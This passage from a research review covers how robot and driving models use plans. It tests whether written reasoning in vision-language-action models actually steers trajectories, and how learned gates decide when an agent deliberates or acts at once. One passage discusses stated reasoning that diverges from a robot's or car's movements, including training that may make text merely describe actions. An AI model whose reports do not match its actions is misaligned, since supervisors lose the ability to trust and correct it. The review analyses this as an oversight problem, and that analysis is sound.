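This was a single scene, and the researchers judged the spread from plotted trajectories. Manalu and colleagues used 349 driving events with three random seeds and found an average shift of about half a metre, but the shift in any one scene could be small or absent. The single scene is therefore weak evidence against their result. It's also odd that Alpamayo-1.5 ignored the text even with its cameras and motion history hidden. The replacement text may not have reached the part of the network that generates trajectories, although Chembu and colleagues conclude that this part doesn't use the text.

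The main benchmark compares what models can explain with how they drive. Across 13 models, accuracy on questions about cause and effect in traffic had almost no correlation with trajectory error. When a question described a change to the scene, most models' trajectories didn't adapt properly. ORION's trajectory stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases.

But the cameras still showed the original scene in these tests. A good driver who can see a green light shouldn't brake because a sentence mentions a red one. A planner that checked its plan against the scene would also reject the false text, just as the Sokoban network may have rejected edits that would have trapped a box. A fairer test would use a scene where the original plan and the changed one are both reasonable.

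### A plan that matters when the choice is open

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as a Distribution*, created such a situation with two identical cubes and an instruction that didn't specify which one to pick up. They added an explicit plan to π0, an earlier version of π0.5. The plan, called the Generative Plan Latent, is a short list of numbers, z, that represents a decision such as which cube to grasp. A small flow-matching network generates z from the scene and the instruction, and the part of π0 that produces actions receives z as an extra input.

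Because the network refines z in several steps, the researchers could steer it along the way. They trained a classifier to estimate which cube an unfinished plan would lead to, and used it to adjust each step:

new direction of refinement = usual direction + w × direction that makes the requested cube more likely

Increasing w raised the share of runs in which the robot followed the request from 0.48 to 0.94. Applying the same kind of guidance directly to π0's actions gave no reliable improvement. A choice between cubes is a single decision in z but is spread over many numbers in an action chunk.

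A written plan controlled the robot's movements much less than the plan latent did. The researchers measured how much more often the robot lifted a given cube when the plan named that cube than when it named the other one. The difference was 54 percentage points with the plan latent and 2 with text, although the robot with the written plan lifted a cube more often overall. This doesn't prove that words are a poor format for plans, because the network had learned to use z through a specially trained connection. When the researchers gave the text a similar connection, the robot stopped grasping properly, so that comparison was uninformative.

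Cercola and colleagues argue that an explicit plan affects behaviour only if it contains information about the decision that the robot can't already get from its observation. They measure the overlap as

R = 1 − H / ln m

where m is the number of options and H is the error (cross-entropy) of a probe that predicts the decision from the scene and instruction. With two options, R is 0 if the probe can only guess and 1 if it always knows the answer. A well-calibrated probe that is 88% sure of each choice gives an R of 0.47.

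R had that value when they trained the plan generator on π0.5's habitual choices in LIBERO scenes, and the plan had a weak effect on which object the robot used (19 points). When they replaced those demonstrations with pairs in which the robot chose different bowls in the same scene, R fell to 0 and the plan's effect rose to 65 points. The same idea may explain why policies in the earlier LIBERO-Object tests kept reaching for the original object.

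Plans also helped in another test, where the target was hidden partway through the movement. A robot that kept its earlier plan had a success rate up to 36 percentage points higher than the original π0, and it also did much better than a robot that formed a new plan from each obstructed image.

All of these experiments took place in simulation, mostly in scenes designed to allow more than one choice. Adding the plan input also made grasping less reliable, and none of the four effect sizes the researchers predicted for LIBERO was correct.

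### What a readable plan is worth

Even a written plan that controls the movement may be a stored response to a familiar scene. Embodied chain-of-thought normally produces one plan and follows it, without comparing it with others. Cercola and colleagues added a comparison step to their plan latent. In a task where the robot could move three objects in any order, they generated several plans, scored them with a network trained on the results of earlier runs, and favoured those with shorter arm movements. This is planning in the full sense, but the researchers designed the comparison. Comparing plans this way could suit a robot with little time, because generating each one takes about an eightieth of the computation needed for a written trace.

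A plan can be useful to someone supervising a robot even if it doesn't cause the movement. AutoVLA's text predicts fairly well whether the car will go left or right, although changing the stated decision has little effect on the car's path. Such predictions may fail in unusual conditions, as they did when Song and colleagues mirrored the car's recent path. Correcting the text also may not correct the movement.

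A person can't read and check a new plan every second, but software could compare the stated manoeuvre with the trajectory before the car moves. With AutoVLA, this check would have raised an alarm in 15 of the 202 scenes, which is few enough to be useful. With Alpamayo-1.5, it would have raised an alarm in 84 of 155 scenes, so the car could hardly stop for every alarm.

Some developers try to remove this disagreement through training. Astribot Team (2025), in *Mind to Hand*, used reinforcement learning to make a two-armed robot's actions more consistent with its reasoning, and according to Chembu and colleagues, Alpamayo's training includes a similar reward. But training can increase a reward for agreement either by making the movements follow the text or by making the text describe movements the robot would have made anyway. Only the first gives a supervisor control over the robot, and developers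 can't tell which they have trained until they edit the text and watch what the robot does.

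## How agents learn when to deliberate and when to act at once

A robot that writes out its reasoning can take a second to choose one action, and a video-first WAM takes most of a second to predict one future. A robot could accept that delay at every step or avoid it by never deliberating, but some recent agents learn to deliberate only when the result is likely to be worth the wait.

### When thinking pays

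An agent should deliberate before acting when

expected gain from a better action > expected loss while the world moves on.

In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trace this rule to Russell and Wefald, who in 1991 defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in a decision minus the loss from carrying it out.

Suppose the doorway robot's quick response to a box is to head for the second doorway. This is a mistake 30% of the time, perhaps because the door is locked, and each mistake wastes 10 seconds. A planner with a good map would avoid these mistakes and save 3 seconds on average. If the robot stands still for 2 seconds to plan, the net saving is 1 second.

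Now suppose people keep opening, locking and blocking doors, with an average of T seconds between changes. If the changes come at random, the plan is still right after 2 seconds with probability e^(−2/T). If an outdated plan is no better on average than the quick response, the robot should plan when

3 × e^(−2/T) > 2,

which is true when T is above about 4.9 seconds.

The robot can reduce its loss by setting off for the second doorway while the planner runs. It loses no time if the planner selects this route. In the 30% of cases where the planner selects the other route, the robot has driven the wrong way for 2 seconds and needs 2 more to return, so the average loss is 1.2 seconds.

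| Average time between changes | Chance that the plan is still right | Expected gain | Net gain if the robot waits | Net gain if it drives while planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 90% | 2.7 s | +0.7 s | +1.5 s |
| 3 s | 51% | 1.5 s | −0.5 s | +0.3 s |
| 1 s | 14% | 0.4 s | −1.6 s | −0.8 s |

In a quiet building, the robot should plan whether or not it can keep moving while it does so. If something changes every 3 seconds, it should plan only if it can keep moving, and if something changes every second, it should act at once. A real robot doesn't know these numbers, and they vary from one moment to the next, so it has to estimate from the current situation whether planning will work better than acting at once.

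### A gate in front of a planner

Ramstedt and Pal gave their agents exactly one step to compute each action. Muppidi and colleagues let the agent choose the delay, and call this variable-delay real-time reinforcement learning. Their planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations from the current position, focuses on the moves that look best, and picks the one it has explored most. More simulations produce better moves but take longer.

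Choosing how long to plan also takes time, and the world keeps moving while the agent chooses. An agent that planned this choice carefully would first have to decide how long to spend on it, and so on, and might never act. Muppidi and colleagues avoid this with a gate, a small network that picks a planning time in a single pass. The pass is so much faster than a search that the delay hardly matters.

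In *Pac-Man*, *Tetris* and *Snake*, the gate picks a number of frames, k, from 1 to 4:

1. The planner starts searching from the current frame and runs 32 simulations per frame.
2. For the next k − 1 frames, the planner's neural network chooses moves without any search, which takes about 2 milliseconds per move.
3. The search simulates the same moves, so it looks for a good action in the state the game will have reached when the search ends.
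4. On the last frame, the agent plays the move that the search found, and the gate chooses again.

The researchers trained the gate by reinforcement learning on the game's ordinary rewards, with no separate charge for thinking. Training values each choice of k as

rewards during the k frames + γᵏ × value of the state that follows,

where γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If a ghost catches Pac-Man during a long search, the agent loses the rewards it would have collected afterwards, so the gate learns what delay costs without anyone specifying it.

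The other two games were *Speed Hex* and *Speed Go*, in which the board stays still but thinking uses up the player's clock. The table compares the gate with the best strategy that always plans for the same length of time. Scores for the board games come from matches between strategies, and a score of 0.5 means the two were evenly matched.

| Game | Learned gate | Best fixed planning time |
|---|---|---|
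| *Pac-Man* | 2,370 | 2,149 |
| *Tetris* | 45.6 | 27.6 |
| *Snake* | 16.5 | 14.9 |
| *Speed Hex* | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| *Speed Go* | 0.59 | 0.51 |

In the first three games, every strategy averages 32 simulations per frame, so the gate does better because it times its searches well, not because it computes more. The improvement is large in *Tetris* but less certain in *Pac-Man* and *Snake*, because the gates scored only 2,246 and 15.2 in another set of runs, much closer to the fixed strategies' scores.

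The gate planned in different situations in each game. In *Tetris*, it reacted on nearly empty boards, where almost any placement will do, and usually planned on crowded ones. In *Snake*, it mostly reacted but planned more when the snake had few safe moves left. In *Pac-Man*, it reacted when a ghost was close and planned longest when the ghosts were far away. A caption in the paper describes the gate as planning deeply when the state is dangerous or constrained, which fits *Tetris* and *Snake* but is the opposite of what happened in *Pac-Man*. Both patterns make sense under the inequality, since a crowded *Tetris* board increases the gain from a good move and a nearby ghost increases the loss from a late one.

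Part of the *Pac-Man* gate's skill may come from a simpler rule based on the number of steps elapsed. The gate planned less as an episode went on, and hiding the step count from it lowered its score from 2,246 to 1,571, more than hiding any other input. Hiding the raw view of the maze did not lower the score, although the gate could still get information about the maze from the planner's network.

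To test the gates without pausing the game, Muppidi and colleagues ran the game on one graphics processor and the planner on another. At 9 frames per second, a four-frame search has 444 milliseconds to finish, and the doorway robot would travel 44 centimetres in that time. The gates worked without retraining, and their scores stayed close to those from simulation. The setup failed when the hardware was too slow. In *Tetris* at 12 frames per second, the slowest of the three processor types missed half its deadlines.

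### Planning where the reactive policy is unreliable

Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, trained a gate to choose between a reactive network and a planner that looks a short, medium or long way ahead. The reactive network had learned to copy the planner on half the tasks, so it was competent on those but often failed on the others. The planner used A* search and an accurate world model that the researchers supplied.

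Each reactive step takes one unit of time. A plan of k steps takes αk units to compute and k units to carry out. With α = 0.5, the usual setting, a ten-step plan takes 15 units, so it is worthwhile if the reactive network would need more than 15 steps to get equally far.

The gate receives the distance to the goal, its own previous choice and an uncertainty score, along with a short history of all three. It isn't given the scene itself, because an unfamiliar scene could lead to errors in the gate just as in the reactive network. The uncertainty score is high when four versions of the reactive network produce different or uncertain outputs, which is more likely in unfamiliar situations.

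| Task | Gate | Always react | Best fixed planning depth | Share of the gate's choices that were reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44% |
| Key and door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 24% |
| Simulated arm among obstacles | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Continuous navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20% |

The first three columns of results give the average time per task, including planning, so lower is better. The gate did best on all five tasks, though it was only slightly better than a fixed planner on two of them.

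Labiosa and Hanna conclude that the agent learned to plan in states the reactive network had not been trained on. When they increased the proportion of familiar tasks, the share of reactive choices rose roughly in proportion, and when every task was familiar, the agent stopped planning. Without the uncertainty score, the time for pushing boxes tripled to 73.9. In continuous navigation, the gate seemed to call the planner when the reactive network got the agent stuck against an object.

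This evidence is indirect because it comes mostly from how often the gate chose each option overall. The shares are also hard to interpret, since one long plan counts as a single choice but replaces many reactive steps. An agent that reacted throughout familiar tasks and planned throughout unfamiliar ones could make far more than half of its choices reactively. Comparing the gate's choices in familiar and unfamiliar states would test this more directly.

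An uncertainty score also can't detect every mistake. Even if the doorway robot found the second doorway locked a minute ago, the box ahead still looks familiar, and all four networks might confidently agree on turning left. The gate then wouldn't call the planner.

The gate chose planning less often when plans were less reliable. When Labiosa and Hanna added a small amount of random noise to the agent's actions, the share of reactive choices rose from about 45% to 70%, mostly because the agent made fewer long plans. Errors build up over a long plan because the agent carries it out without checking the result. However, the environment pauses while the planner computes, so the agent never receives an outdated plan.

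In another experiment, the reactive network kept learning from the planner's actions while the gate learned when to plan. As amortised planning developed during training, the gate called the planner less and less, and eventually not at all.

### Language models that think too long

Language models can plan without a search program, but their reasoning is often slow. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests them in the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, three games that keep running while the model thinks. The agent crosses a busy road, steers a snake towards food that soon disappears, or cooks with a partner who doesn't wait. The paper measures time in tokens, the pieces of words a model writes one after another, so that results don't depend on hardware.

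One study compared three agents based on DeepSeek models. The reactive agent gives a short answer at every step. The planning agent reasons for as many steps as it needs, then carries out a sequence of moves. The third agent, AgileThinker, runs a planning model and a reactive model at once. The planning model reasons without interruption. Near the end of each step, the reactive model reads the latest state and the planning model's unfinished reasoning, then chooses a move.

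When Wen and colleagues cut the time per step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, and AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The reactive agent coped with time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. In one game, the planning agent worked out a route for the snake, but the snake had moved by the time the plan was ready, and following it drove the snake into a wall.

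These games are very slow compared with robot control. At the speed the researchers measured, generating 4,000 tokens took about three minutes, as long as Shakey's planner needed for its quickest plans. When they ran the games on a real clock, each step lasted six minutes. AgileThinker also doesn't learn when to think, because both models always run. Its designers set how much of each step the reactive model may use, and the best setting was about 5,000 tokens in the road-crossing game and 2,000 in the other two.

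In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured how much slow thinking hurts an agent's performance in HAZARD, a simulator in which an agent rescues objects from fire, flood or wind. The simulator normally pauses while a model computes, but they made it advance 30 frames for every second of computation while the agent stood still.

Which agents did best depended on whether the simulator paused while the model computed its next action. In the fire scenes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet saved 77% of the objects' value with the pause and 10% without it. GPT-3.5, a weaker but much faster model, saved 65% with the pause and 44% without it. A simple rule-based agent saved 33% and 35%. An agent that kept moving while it waited for the model would probably have lost less.

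The researchers' agent, RRARA, uses a language model to list several objects to fetch in order. It works through the list while another model checks in the background whether its current action still makes sense. RRARA scored an average of 0.44 across the three hazards, compared with 0.25 for the best ordinary language-model agent, which used GPT-3.5.

Much of that gap has other causes. RRARA used models fine-tuned on demonstrations by GPT-5, and similar fine-tuning raised the score of GPT-3.5 alone to 0.35. The list without the background checks scored 0.40, so the checks added only 0.04. The list seems to help mainly because one slow computation covers several errands, which cut the average wait before an action from 2.5 seconds to 0.4.

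### Limiting replanning on a real arm

In *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) used a physical robot arm to test a limit on replanning. A 14-billion-parameter language model wrote the plans and OpenVLA carried them out. Each request for a new plan includes a record of what has happened so far, so requests get longer and slower as a task goes on.

The BRACE system allows a new plan only if something has triggered a request and enough steps have passed since both the last request and the last change of plan. It relaxes these rules after repeated failures. It also shortens the planner's text input. A robot arm attempted each task 25 times with each method.

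| Task | Method | Successes | New plans per attempt | 95% of plans ready within | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up fruit | plan once | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| | unlimited replanning | 6 | 3.4 | 29.4 s | 42.7% |
| | BRACE | 10 | 1.9 | 22.8 s | 18.6% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | plan once | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| | unlimited replanning | 3 | 3.8 | 34.7 s | 61.3% |
| | BRACE | 8 | 2.2 | 26.1 s | 27.5% |

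BRACE succeeded four or five more times per task than unlimited replanning, but with so few attempts the difference could be chance. If the gain is real, it may come more from the shorter text than from the waiting rules. In a simplified simulation of the rules alone, the best version had no waiting periods and succeeded 98.3% of the time. Requiring three steps between requests lowered success to 81.7%, and requiring each plan to last at least two steps lowered it to 75.0%.

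Even with BRACE, some plans took more than 20 seconds. That delay may be acceptable for fruit on a table, but the doorway robot would have driven past both doorways long before its plan was ready.

### Slow modules, fast modules and stale advice

The arm has a two-speed design, in which a slow module decides what to do and a fast one controls the movement. Labiosa and Hanna cite another example, Gemini Robotics (2025), which runs a small, fast model on the robot and a larger, slower one in the cloud. GlanceWAM divides the work similarly, generating its imagined frames in the background.

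The fast module always works with advice based on old observations. If the slow module needs d seconds for each computation and starts the next one immediately, its newest output is based on an observation that is d seconds old when the output arrives and 2d seconds old when the next output replaces it. If d is half a second, the doorway robot acts on advice based on what it saw 50 centimetres to 1 metre further back.

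The harm from outdated advice depends on what the advice contains. "Use the second doorway" remains good advice until a door or an obstacle changes, while "turn left by 20 degrees" may be wrong within a fraction of a second. A slow module should therefore pass on goals or subtasks and leave the details of movement to a module that receives the current image. The robot may still head for the second doorway after someone has moved the box that blocked the first. This wastes time but need not cause a collision if the fast module is good.

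Designers have tried several ways to deal with stale advice. In AgileThinker, the fast model reads the current state alongside the old reasoning and doesn't have to follow that reasoning. GlanceWAM gives its action expert the time remaining until the moment shown in the imagined frame. Muppidi and colleagues avoid part of the problem by searching from the state in which the planned move will take effect, but this requires an exact simulator and a predictable fast policy.

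Zheng and colleagues instead measure how stale a plan is:

staleness = λ₁ × time passed + λ₂ × agent's movement + λ₃ × changes to objects + λ₄ × changes to the hazard

The weights λ set how much each kind of change counts, and changes to valuable objects count for more. When the total reaches 0.6, the agent discards its list and asks for a new one. This suits a world where long quiet periods alternate with sudden changes, because the agent doesn't have to replan on a fixed schedule. However, the agent can only count changes it has noticed.

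A slow module can also plan the next action while the current one is under way. *PACE*, a planning system for simulated kitchens that is unrelated to the table tennis method of the same name, does this with a language model. If an action takes 4 seconds and the model writes 150 tokens a second, it has time for about 540 tokens after overheads. A handwritten formula sets the token budget and increases it after failures. Two-thirds of the thinking took place while the robot was acting, but the system completed only 10% of its tasks. Saving time therefore did little to make its plans reliable.

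### Learned timing and supplied planning

Most of these systems combine learned parts with parts that their designers wrote or set by hand.

| System | How it decides when to plan | What does the planning |
|---|---|---|
| Muppidi and colleagues | gate trained by reinforcement learning | tree search with an exact simulator and a trained network |
| Labiosa and Hanna | gate trained by reinforcement learning | A* search with a supplied world model |
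| AgileThinker | always plans and reacts in parallel | language model trained to reason |
| RRARA | handwritten staleness score, plus checks by a language model | fine-tuned language model |
| BRACE | handwritten triggers and waiting rules | pretrained language model |

Only the first two agents learned from reward when to plan. Researchers gave both of them the search procedure and an accurate model of the world, so these results show that good timing can emerge from training, but not that planning itself can. The language models learned to reason through training, but their designers prompted them to produce plans and decided how the agent would use those plans.

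Some researchers have had agents learn more of this process. Muppidi and colleagues cite Thinker and Dynamic Thinker, two systems whose agents use a learned world model and choose when to imagine alternative futures. The systems' designers still provided the mechanism for imagining them.

The Sokoban network comes closest to learning both how to plan and when to plan, since its habit of circling before a push that it can't undo also emerged from training. But the game changes only when the network moves, and each extra step carries only a small penalty.

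Researchers could train the same network on a version of Sokoban in which some boxes drift while the player moves. If the network had learned to weigh the benefit of thinking against the harm of delay, it should still circle before an irreversible push when nearby boxes were stationary, but push at once when a drifting box was about to block the way. If it circled equally often in both cases, the circling would be a fixed habit. Researchers could then add waiting steps, as in the original experiments, to test whether the extra computation still led to better pushes or whether the boxes had moved too far for it to help.
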